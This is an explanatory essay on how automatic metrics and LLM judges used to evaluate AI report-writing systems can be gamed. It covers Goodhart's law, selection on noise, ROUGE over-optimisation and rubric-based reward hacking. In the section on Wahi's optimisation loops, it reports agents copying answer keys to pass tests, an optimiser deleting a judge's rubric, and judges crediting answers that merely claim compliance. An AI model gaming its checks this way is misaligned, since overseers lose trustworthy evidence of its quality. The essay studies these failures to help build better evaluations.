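# Whether a quality metric and its audit can both be gamed, and what would confirm that a professional report is good

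## What is being claimed when a report-writing system is said to have improved?

A professional report is a document that a specialist writes so that somebody else can make a decision. An investment note makes the case for buying or selling a security. A situation report describes what has happened in an emergency and what the people managing it may face next. Lawyers review how the law applies to a client's position, and clinicians review the evidence for a treatment. Readers commission these reports because they usually lack the time or training to do the work themselves, which also limits how well they can tell a good report from a poor one.

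Software now writes professional reports too. A "deep research" system is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it. The system splits a request into steps, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. When a developer announces that a new version writes better reports, the evidence is usually a score, and often also a second check by another language model.

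### What makes a report good

A report can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the one fact the decision depends on. It can cite a source for each claim and still argue badly, or argue well about a question the reader did not ask. Quality therefore has several parts: accuracy, sourcing (whether the cited documents support the claims), coverage, reasoning, relevance to the request, and usefulness to the reader.

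Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to write these parts down in full in *DEER*, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) whose 50 tasks each call for an expert report. The team collected 80 standards from 20 fields, including a code of conduct for investment professionals, the US rules of evidence and guidelines for reporting clinical trials. A panel of experts merged them into seven dimensions with 25 subdimensions, and ten outside specialists then passed or failed each item. The specialists came from computing, biology, chemistry, mathematics and psychology, but not law, finance or medicine, so the list has had less scrutiny from the professions that write most of the reports described above.

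The dimensions do not move together. Here are the marks out of ten for two of the systems that Han and colleagues scored, both since superseded:

| Dimension | GPT-5.2, reasoning, no web search | Qwen3-235B, deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Request fulfilment | 5.54 | 4.22 |
| Analytical soundness | 6.21 | 4.80 |
| Structural coherence | 7.20 | 5.12 |
| Format and style | 8.02 | 7.05 |
| Ethics and compliance | 7.97 | 7.12 |
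| Information integrity | 2.11 | 6.44 |
| Information sufficiency | 4.16 | 7.90 |
| Mean | 5.89 | 6.09 |

GPT-5.2 had no web access in this setting, which probably explains its low marks for sourced information. It leads on the other five dimensions, but Qwen3 has the higher mean. A firm that replaced GPT-5.2 with Qwen3 could truthfully announce a better overall score, but a reader who cared mostly about the reasoning would be worse off. The ranking depends on the choice to weight all seven dimensions equally.

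The *target quality* behind any such scheme is content that is true, relevant, sufficient and usable for the reader's decision. The marks in the table come from a language model and an automatic claim checker, so they too are proxies for the target quality.

### How developers tune a system and check the result

Measuring target quality directly is slow. To compare their scoring method with human opinion, Han and colleagues needed 90 ratings of 45 reports by specialists in each report's subject. Their automatic scoring cost about $0.50 to $1.00 per report, so a developer who wants to test changes daily will use that instead.

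A *proxy* is any measurable stand-in for target quality. One common kind is the *automatic metric*, which a program computes by a fixed rule. Examples are the number of citations, the overlap with a reference report, and the share of required headings present. The other common kind is the *LLM judge*, a language model that grades a report or picks the better of two. A judge usually works from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. The rubric in DEER has 101 items, some on whether a required component is present and others on how well it is executed. The judge gives each item a mark from 1 to 10 with a short reason. It also receives a subject specialist's notes on what an adequate report on that task must contain.

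Development then usually runs like this:

1. The developer assembles a set of tasks, and the system writes a report on each.
2. A proxy scores the reports. The score that decides which changes survive is the *development signal*.
3. The developer changes something, runs the tasks again, and keeps the change if the score goes up.
4. This repeats until the score levels off or the time runs out.
5. At the end comes an *audit*, a check on the improvement that the developer intends to stand apart from the development signal. People may carry it out, but an LLM judge often does.

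*Optimisation pressure* is how hard the developer pursues the score, and it takes several forms. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring reports become more likely. A system can also write ten drafts and submit the one that scores best, or revise one draft until the scorer passes it. Developers also edit prompts, search tools and templates by hand and check the score after each change.

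A developer who tries many versions of a system and keeps the one that scores highest is also optimising, even without an algorithm. Suppose twenty versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution. The highest score will be, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above their common mean, so it will look like an improvement to anyone who sees only that score, even though the version is no better than the others.

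The standard protection is to test on *held-out tasks*, which nobody has used to choose, tune or stop anything during development. The false gain in the example came from luck on the old tasks, so it disappears when the winner runs on new ones. Held-out tasks don't protect against a systematic fault in the proxy, because it affects scores on new tasks too. Once a developer changes the system in response to the held-out results, those tasks have become part of development and no longer offer the same protection.

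### A supplier-risk example

A hypothetical pump maker buys parts from several hundred suppliers and has a system that writes supplier-risk reports. Each report goes to a purchasing manager, who must decide whether to renew a contract, ask for guarantees or line up a second supplier. The target quality is a true and sufficient account of how likely the supplier is to fail on its deliveries in the coming year, in a form the manager can act on.

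The firm cannot wait a year to judge each version. It picks 60 suppliers, and for each one an analyst lists the sources a careful report would use, such as filed accounts, court records, sanctions lists and the trade press. The development signal is *source coverage*, the share of the listed sources that the report cites at least once. Over three months the developers try 40 versions of the prompts and search tools, and average coverage rises from 58% to 81%.

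For the audit, the firm takes 40 suppliers that were not used in the tuning. The original and final versions of the system each write a report on each supplier, and an LLM judge compares each pair using a rubric on accuracy, thoroughness and clarity. The judge picks the final version's report in 28 of the 40 pairs. The firm then tells its purchasing managers that the reports have improved.

Source coverage was a sensible choice of metric. Before anyone counted sources, analysts' reports that drew on more of the right documents were probably better. That relationship may not hold after 40 rounds of selection for coverage.

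### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists encountered this problem in monetary policy. Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, found that the amount of money people held had a stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this finding to argue for controlling credit through interest rates instead of direct limits on lending. Within a couple of years, the relationship no longer held for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Banks had begun to compete for deposits under the new rules, so the old data no longer described their behavior. The relationship still held for a narrower measure of money. Goodhart saw a similar pattern in other countries, where the measure that failed was almost always the one the central bank had adopted as its indicator.

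Goodhart made the point in a half-joking footnote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers the following year, traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". As Goodhart (2006) words the law, a pattern that people have found in past data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, which its publisher later put online as *‘Improving ratings’* (2009). Her version is blunter, since Goodhart was describing a relationship between two quantities and claimed only that it tends to fail. In the supplier example, that relationship is between source coverage and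 usefulness to the purchasing manager, and several mechanisms can break it.

The psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes. He presented a version of his paper in May 1974 and published it in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976). Under Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt" the very activities that it was supposed to track.

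The second half goes further than Goodhart, as the examples in the reprint, Campbell (2011), show. Some authorities judged police departments by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by leaving complaints unrecorded, which made the rate misleading. They could also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, so the measure distorted justice as well. In a teaching experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost that value when the scores became the goal. For the pump maker, the equivalent of the second half would be reports that get worse while coverage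 climbs, because the search for one more citable document crowds out the analysis.

Campbell described his own evidence as mostly anecdotal. Both laws are good reasons to check whether 81% coverage is a real gain for this firm, but neither gives a rate or a threshold that would settle it.

### Whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as proneness to anxiety. If an employer only wants a test to predict a definite outcome, the tester can simply correlate the two. But when a test is supposed to measure a quality that no available criterion fully defines, the tester has to investigate *construct validity*, which is whether the score reflects the quality people take it to measure. No available criterion fully defines report quality either, so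 the firm needs to check the construct validity of its scores.

They recommend looking for evidence that would separate rival explanations of a score. In their example, a test correlates with how much students' palms sweat after news of a failed exam. Either anxiety or academic ambition could explain that correlation. If the test also agrees with friends' ratings of tenseness and with another anxiety scale, and shows almost no relation to social class or career aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation. A rise in source coverage also has rival explanations. The system may be reading more of the relevant documents, or it may have started adding a citation for each type of source whether or not the document affects the assessment.

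The audit's validity is also open to question because, as Cronbach and Meehl warn, sometimes "the criterion is no more valid than the test". They imagine a new test of rigidity that is checked against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist turns out to have rated one patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. If the test and the psychiatrist agree, we can safely conclude only that both pick up some common factor. Source coverage and the LLM judge both favour the pump maker's newer reports. They may both be responding to quality, or they may share the error of favouring long, heavily cited text.

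*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) distinguishes the hidden scientific value of a submission, *T*, from the score that reviewers give it, *S*. It defines *truth-coupling* as the correlation between the two, ρ = Corr(*S*, *T*). In its model, reviewers who lack the means to verify a paper fall back on a proxy equal to *T* + Δ, where the error Δ includes random noise, overfitting to benchmarks and deliberate gaming.

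The same correlation would be useful for reports, but it only describes how well a score ranks the reports in a particular collection. If tuning adds ten points to every report's score without changing anything of substance, the correlation stays the same even though the reports are no better. A proxy that ranks pairs of reports much as experts do may therefore still be a bad guide to whether this year's reports are better than last year's.

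### The score rose, the reports got better, the reports match professional work

The firm's announcement could mean any of these, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that the score rose is about a number, and the firm can support it by running the same scorer on the old and new versions and disclosing that it tried 40 versions. Because picking the best of 40 inflates the winning score, the firm should also have an analyst list the expected sources for the 40 held-out suppliers and compute coverage of those sources.

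The claim that the reports got better compares their target quality with that of reports from the system's earlier version. Measuring coverage for more suppliers cannot establish this claim. The evidence has to come from a source that does not make the same mistakes as the coverage score. Specialists could check the claims in both sets of reports against the underlying documents, or the firm could wait and see which suppliers failed. The judge's 28 out of 40 is also evidence, but its strength depends on which mistakes the judge shares with the coverage score.

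To claim that the reports match professional work, the firm needs to compare them instead with reports that experienced analysts write on the same suppliers, with the same documents and a realistic deadline. A system can improve a great deal and remain well below that standard. Benchmark scores alone do not supply this comparison. The main results of Han and colleagues compare 16 system configurations and include no human-written reports, so the best mean score, 6.62 out of 10, does not show what a competent specialist would have scored. Even if the system matched the analysts in a fair comparison, the purchasing manager would still not know whether its reports help predict which suppliers will fail, because the analysts themselves may not be good at predicting this.

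## How does an automatic metric rise while the reports get no better?

The pump maker's source coverage rose from 58% to 81%, which could have several different causes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimisation can break the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Selection can favour lucky errors, or push the proxy to extreme values where the old relationship no longer holds. The people who rely on the measure may intervene in a way that breaks the causal link, or someone with other aims may game it. These problems often occur together, but a developer can fix one without fixing the others.

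### Selection on noise

Most scores contain some random error. A system may find a court record on one run and miss it on the next, so its coverage changes even though the system is the same. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy *M* equals the goal *G* plus normally distributed noise. Anyone who picks the highest *M* is therefore selecting for luck as well as quality.

Suppose a system writes ten drafts of a report and submits the one with the highest score. True quality varies between drafts with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the scorer's error has a standard deviation of 4, so the scores have a standard deviation of 5. On average, the winning score will be 7.7 points above the mean. Quality accounts for only 9/25 of the variance in scores, so the winning draft is about 2.8 points better than a typical one, little more than a third of its lead in score.

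When all the candidates are equally good, like the twenty versions in the earlier example, the whole gain is luck. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) work out how such a "null loop" would look to its developers. The loop scores an initial system and then *N* proposed changes on the same development tasks, and accepts each proposal that beats the best score so far. Every proposal has the same true quality as the initial system, and the scoring errors are independent and come from one continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. The audit's errors average zero for any system the loop might select.

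After *i* proposals, the current best is whichever of the *i* + 1 systems had the luckiest error. Each of them is equally likely to be that one, so proposal number *i* beats everything before it with probability 1/(*i* + 1). Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of accepted changes:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1)

For 99 proposals, the sum is about 4.2 accepted changes. If the errors are normal, the final score exceeds the initial one by 2.51σ on average, because the expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51. The expected gain on the audit is zero. The developers would see a few accepted changes, each scoring higher than the last, but none would make the reports better. The false gain grows slowly with the number of candidates they score. Even 1,000 proposals yield only about 6.5 accepted changes.

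For the pump maker's 40 versions, the same formulas give about 3.3 accepted changes and a false gain of about 2.2σ. If a single supplier's coverage varies by 15 percentage points from run to run, σ for the average over 60 suppliers is about 1.9 points. Luck would then explain roughly 4 of the 23 points gained, and the other 19 would need a different explanation. If the firm had tuned on six suppliers instead, luck alone could have produced a gain of 13 points.

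Real development can inflate the score by less or more than these assumptions imply. Versions that run on the same tasks tend to share errors, which cancel when a developer compares their scores. With perfectly correlated errors, the loop would accept nothing. Requiring a minimum margin for acceptance also changes how many versions it accepts. But developers read the failures on the development tasks and write changes to fix them, rather than proposing changes at random, and a fix that works only on those tasks can inflate the score by more than chance would. Chen and colleagues therefore offer the null loop as a reference point, not a bound. The condition on the audit can also fail, for instance when its grader shares the development judge's biases, a case they treat in a separate proposition.

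Evidence from working systems suggests that the problem is moderate. Chen and colleagues cite studies of ImageNet, an image-recognition dataset, and of Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, which found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. In the live self-improvement experiments of *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), at most 20.7% of the changes that competing methods accepted were not real improvements. A stricter rule, which limits the chance of ever accepting a false improvement, cut that share to zero and kept final performance within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

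### Extreme values

The relationship between a metric and quality may not hold outside the range in which people observed it. Suppose the pump maker's analysts used to cite 5 to 25 documents per report, and the better reports cited more. Those reports provide no evidence about whether one with 90 citations would be better still.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways the relationship between a metric and quality can fail at extreme values. The relationship may have been only an approximation, like a straight line fitted to the early part of a curve that later flattens. In that case, the thirtieth citation adds less to a report than the tenth. Or a different process may take over, as when the wind exceeds the speed an instrument can measure. For a report, that would happen once the system had used up the relevant documents and could add citations only from irrelevant ones.

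*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimisation, then fail once stronger optimisation leads somewhere unfamiliar. So if the firm's analysts read the reports from version 10 and found them better, that would be only weak evidence about the reports from version 40.

The damage depends on how often the metric makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) again uses the model *M* = *G* + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between measure and goal. If ξ is normally distributed, the effect is very weak. If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are much more common than huge differences in quality, and the correlation between *M* and *G* becomes negative among the highest scores.

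Citation counts could rise without the reports improving. If a few drafts in ten thousand mistakenly appended several hundred links from a search page, the draft with the most citations would almost certainly be one of them. Source coverage cannot produce such extreme values because it stops at 100%.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the model and includes a case where the proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. A very high score alone is therefore not a sign of trouble. To find out which case applies, a developer must check the highest-scoring reports against something other than the score.

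### Broken causal links

Careful analysts read more documents, which leads to both more citations and better conclusions. A developer who adds "cite at least one source from every category" to the prompt raises the number of citations without any more reading behind them. Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest version of this "metric manipulation" and compare it to a teacher altering pupils' grades.

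*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which informative answers tend to be long, so a learned scorer comes to treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting answers by that scorer's ratings then produces longer answers that are no better. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) notes that good programmers write tests for their code, but a language model can write tests that pass without the effort that normally goes with them.

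Whether higher coverage means better reports depends on what the developer changed. A better search tool that finds more filed accounts could raise both coverage and quality, because it gives the system more information to reason from, whereas an instruction to cite every category might raise only coverage. Testing on held-out suppliers would not distinguish the two cases, because coverage could be near 81% in both. An analyst could instead remove citations from a report one at a time and check whether any statement would have to change. If most citations could be removed without changing a statement, the extra coverage has not made the report better.

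### Deliberate gaming

Manheim and Garrabrant's fourth mechanism requires a second party whose goals differ from those of the metric's user. Suppose the pump maker bought its reports from outside and told bidders it would rank them by source coverage. A bidder could raise its rank by adding an appendix to every report that cites each listed registry and newspaper once. The pump maker would have created the problem by announcing the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

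Automated essay scoring has a long history of this kind of attack. The scoring software measures numerical features that stand in for qualities of writing. Perelman (2020) explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that his BABEL program was meant to show that students could get a high mark by putting the right features into incoherent prose. Given three keywords, the program returns nonsense full of obscure words. Education Week (2014) describes one such essay that scored 5.4 out of 6, placing it in the 90th percentile. According to *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), Perelman showed in 2014 that e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses to grade essays in the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, consistently gave BABEL essays 5 or 6 out of 6.

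ETS researchers responded by building a detector. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) reports that the software can flag BABEL essays without harming a large set of good-faith ones, and adds that BABEL is just one gaming strategy. Perelman replied that the researchers had solved a problem that did not exist, because BABEL was a research tool that students were not using. His point had been that students could insert the same features themselves.

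Later scorers were harder to game, though not because they measured whether an essay made sense. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) tested two neural networks, which gave one BABEL essay only 22 and 18 out of 30. One network marked down rare words such as "legerdemain", contrary to the common belief that obscure vocabulary earns points. But neither network assessed grammar or logic, and the phrase "house is both innumerable and consummate" still raised the score.

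The system in *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) could tell BABEL text from real essays quite reliably, because BABEL text is irrelevant and incoherent. It had more difficulty with ordinary essays that the researchers had altered only by repeating a few sentences. Developers can fix a scorer to resist any trick they know about, but an optimiser that tries thousands of variants may find other tricks first.

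### What overlap scores, citation counts and heading checklists reward

The automatic metrics that developers use for reports are simpler than an essay scorer. Each has a cheap way to score well:

| Metric | What the program computes | A cheap way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a reference report | Words or word sequences that both texts contain | Use the expected vocabulary and adjust the length |
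| Citation count | Number of references | Cite documents that support nothing in the text |
| Source coverage | Share of listed sources that the report cites at least once | Mention each source in passing |
| Heading checklist | Share of required headings present | Print every heading and put filler under it |

Overlap scores such as ROUGE have the longest record. ROUGE is a family of metrics that compare a machine's summary with one that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two summaries share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order.

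*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) trained a system to summarise news articles by predicting the reference summaries word by word, then trained a second version further with ROUGE-L as its reward. ROUGE-1 rose from 38.30 to 41.16. But when five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 on a sample of 100 articles, average readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32. One summary with a ROUGE-1 score of 50 trailed off into "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps."

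A third version, trained on both objectives at once, had a ROUGE-1 of 39.87, lower than the version trained on ROUGE alone but higher than the original system. It received the best human ratings of the three, 7.04 for readability and 7.45 for relevance. ROUGE was still useful as a target as long as the other objective kept the text readable.

In *Answers Unite!* (2019), training on ROUGE-L again raised ROUGE, but the summaries often began sensibly and then became meaningless. They also did worse on metrics based on question answering. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compares two earlier systems and finds that the one with significantly higher ROUGE scores had significantly lower human ratings. The researchers suspect that it scored higher on ROUGE because its summaries were longer, since longer summaries score better in that range. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 769 machine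 translation papers, which found that researchers increasingly relied on differences in BLEU, another overlap score, without significance tests or human evaluation.

Two good reports on the same supplier may share few sentences, so text overlap is a poor measure of report quality. The benchmark by Han and colleagues uses an LLM judge and a claim checker instead. Overlap is still used for narrower tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-review system that compares the passage an AI agent selects with the one a human reviewer flagged. The system divides the number of words found in both passages by the number found in either, and fails any answer that scores below 0.5. An agent that quotes only the 25 operative words of a 60-word clause scores about 0.42 and fails, although human reviewers consider such quotations correct. Selecting on this score would favour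 longer quotations, whether or not the extra words are needed.

### A deleted rubric and a copied answer key

Wahi's contract system was one of several that ran automatic prompt-optimisation loops for some months in 2026. The others dealt with legal compliance and code quality. In each loop, a language model rewrites a prompt, the software tests the new version, and the loop keeps it if the score does not fall.

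In an early prototype, the loop was revising the prompt of an LLM judge that rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability. The loop measured the average difference between the judge's ratings and those of human experts. The optimising model replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without the expected ratings, and the software that read its answers filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the prompt that had no rubric.

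A constant score of 3 can have a lower average error than a judge that identifies the best codebase. Suppose experts rate three codebases 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge rates them 4, 4 and 5. The judge identifies the best one but is off by 1.33 points on average. Scoring all three codebases 3 is off by only 0.67 points on average, though it doesn't distinguish the best from the worst. A program that gives default marks to any part of a report it fails to read would have the same weakness.

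The contract-analysis tests failed more blatantly. Agents with access to the file system passed all 47 cases by copying the expected answers from saved results of earlier runs. One agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that it would output the expected string. The copying was discovered by accident, because one test case had a faulty answer key that no honest analysis would have matched. It required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Once Wahi removed the files and the tools, the pass rate was 68.1%. Four years earlier, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect such manipulation in its own experiments because its models were not capable enough.

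Another loop broke no rules but changed the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not improve.

This is one engineer's account of private systems, and outsiders cannot reproduce it. The test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, mostly fewer than 20, and each pass rate comes from a single run on models from one family. Experts scored only 15 of the 54 codebases in the full code-quality suite, and a model tuned to agree with them labelled the other 39. A fall in error from 0.96 to 0.92 would mean little on its own, but the fact that an empty rubric was promoted does not depend on the exact numbers. Wahi recorded the failures that turned up during other work, so the study cannot show how common they are.

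It also contains a more encouraging result on the largest suite, where one optimisation pass raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 development cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The development gain is therefore unlikely to be luck, although an LLM judge graded both sets.

### Checks that cannot be persuaded

Wahi's remedy is to have a language model and deterministic checks both review each change to a prompt, and to reject any change that fails a check, even if the model approves it. A deterministic check is a rule that a program applies the same way every time. Wahi's rules limit the number of edits, search new prompts for instructions to read files, and confirm that a revised prompt still asks for the same output format. For reports, a program could confirm that every link opens, every quotation appears word for word in the cited document, and the figures in a table add up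 to the total.

These checks guarantee only what their rules test. A program that searches the source for each quotation will reject an invented one, however confident the report sounds and however many times it is resubmitted. But a genuine quotation can mislead out of context, and a correct sum can be based on the wrong year's accounts. A report can also pass every check and leave out a lawsuit that should have determined whether the contract was awarded.

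Source coverage, citation counts and ROUGE are all deterministic, so persuasive writing can't sway how they are calculated, but they may still be easy to raise without making the report better. Being deterministic also doesn't make a score meaningful, since the code that replaced each missing rating with a 3 was deterministic too.

Wahi also acknowledges that the search for file-reading instructions catches only the phrasings somebody thought to list. Three of the eleven kinds of failure in the study have no mechanical fix. In one of them, a judge treated a stray punctuation fragment as more serious than an illegal 36-month contract term. Six of the 13 rejections or reversals logged over roughly fifty iterations were changes that passed both the rules and the model's review, then lowered the pass rate. One lowered it from 88.9% to 33.3%, which only a rerun of the tests revealed. The log also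 includes the deletion of the rubric, but Wahi's narrative credits only a human audit with catching it, so it is unclear whether the rules would have stopped it.

Rerunning the tests helps only if the answer key is right. In one compliance suite, a data import error had marked some clauses as compliant even though the human reviewer had objected to them. The agent correctly reported missing tax clauses and lost marks for it. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

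Deterministic checks therefore work better as conditions that every report must meet than as totals to maximise. Rejecting any report with an unmatched quotation protects against invented quotations, but rewarding the number of matched quotations will fill the reports with them. Somebody still has to decide whether the quotations matter to the purchasing manager, and developers who cannot afford enough human readers give that job to a language model.

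## How does an LLM judge come to reward worse reports?

An LLM judge can assess things that a fixed rule can't, but it also makes mistakes. A developer who keeps every change that raises the judge's score will keep some that mislead the judge as well as some that improve the reports.

### From a rubric to a score

The judge receives the request, the text and the rubric. For each criterion it gives a short explanation and answers yes or no, and a program combines the answers into a score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical formula. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*ₖ, positive for something the text should do and negative for a fault. If the judge finds that the criterion holds, *g*ₖ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The score is

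*R* = [Σ₊ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ + Σ₋ |*w*ₖ|(1 − *g*ₖ)] / Σ |*w*ₖ|

where Σ₊ covers the criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ those with negative weights. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a text gains points both for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding faults.

Suppose the pump maker's rubric has four criteria, and a report gives the size of the supplier's debt but not the date it falls due:

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
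|---|---|---|---|
| States the supplier's debt and when it falls due | 3 | No | 0 |
| Lists pending court cases | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Estimates the risk of missed deliveries | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Contains a claim that its source contradicts | −2 | No | 2 |

The correct score is 7 out of 10, or 0.7. A judge that accepts the debt figure as good enough gives 1.0, so finding the due date would not raise the system's score.

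The score can mislead even when the judge makes no mistakes. None of the four criteria covers the supplier's factories, so a report could correctly be scored 1.0 without mentioning that the only factory is about to close. A better judge would stop giving credit for the incomplete debt figure, but the criteria would still omit the factories.

### Credit for content that is missing

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how often a judge wrongly gives credit as training proceeds. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring ones. *Reward hacking* means raising the score while moving away from what it is supposed to represent.

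The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. The researchers trained it four times, on medical or science questions and with a weak or a strong judge. Each of the 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions had its own rubric and called for an answer much shorter than a research report.

The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On answers from before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields, but it costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak judges.

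Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = Σ *w*ₖ*N*ₖ*J*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ*N*ₖ

Here *N*ₖ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion *k* now but did not at the previous check, and *J*ₖ is 1 if no panel model credits it. The sums cover 300 test questions in each field. The measure is deliberately conservative, since one panel model's agreement is enough to clear a credit.

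| Field | Weak judge, first check to last | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

During the medical run with the weak judge, the share of new credit that went to criteria no panel model accepted rose from about 39% to nearly two-thirds. With the strong judge, the share showed no upward trend. The team repeated the weak-judge medical run on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. The share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem was not limited to the smallest model.

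Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits and sorted them into three kinds:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. The debt figure without a due date is an example.
- In 35%, the judge treated something implied as if the answer had stated it. A supplier report might recommend a second source without explaining why, and still get credit for the explanation.
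- In 29%, the judge matched too loosely. It accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

Both judges made these errors even though the grading instructions told them to answer no unless the text met every part of a criterion, with an exception for lists of examples. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same, which suggests that the difficulty lies in this kind of grading and not in one model. GPT-5.4 described each error and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types, so the types also depend on models.

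The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all five models with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using an agreement measure that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 75 to 76. The weak judge is clearly worse, but this comparison gives no reason to trust the panel over the strong judge. Some of the 15% to 28% in the table's last column may therefore be disagreement about hard cases. The panel could also share errors with the training judges, which would make the true rates higher.

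Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found that an LLM judge gave credit to answers for merely claiming to meet the requirements. They trained a model to imitate answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. After 600 steps, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of its answers to science questions for describing their own correctness, structure or compliance. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an added instruction not to give credit for such claims alone, the average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

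One of those answers described a physics derivation without carrying it out and received a perfect score. Another model attempted the actual derivation and received 0.648. That model's training had started differently, with a larger model giving feedback on its own answers. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading barely changed its score. Wrong credit on this scale is therefore avoidable, but the judge's original scores did not show that only one of the models had the problem.

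### Scores that keep rising after quality has peaked

Training against a weak judge helped at first. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, where the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. When the model was trained against the strong judge, its HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

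Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), which studied reward models, networks trained to predict a score for an answer. As optimisation against the reward model continued, the score that stood for true quality rose and then fell. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Rubrics are open to the same problem, although they looked like an improvement because they spell out what the score rewards.

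*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked how two LLM judges scored a model's answers to questions outside the training set as training progressed. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about twenty times as much, regraded the answers every 20 steps. On the hard part of HealthBench, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

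A judge whose errors change as the answers change could produce this divergence, but, as they point out, a judge that was always too generous by the same amount could not, because it would only shift the whole curve up. They therefore also examined individual criteria and found that the training judge's errors were almost all in the answers' favour. CHERRL, a controlled experiment that plants known biases in a judge, reproduces the same failure.

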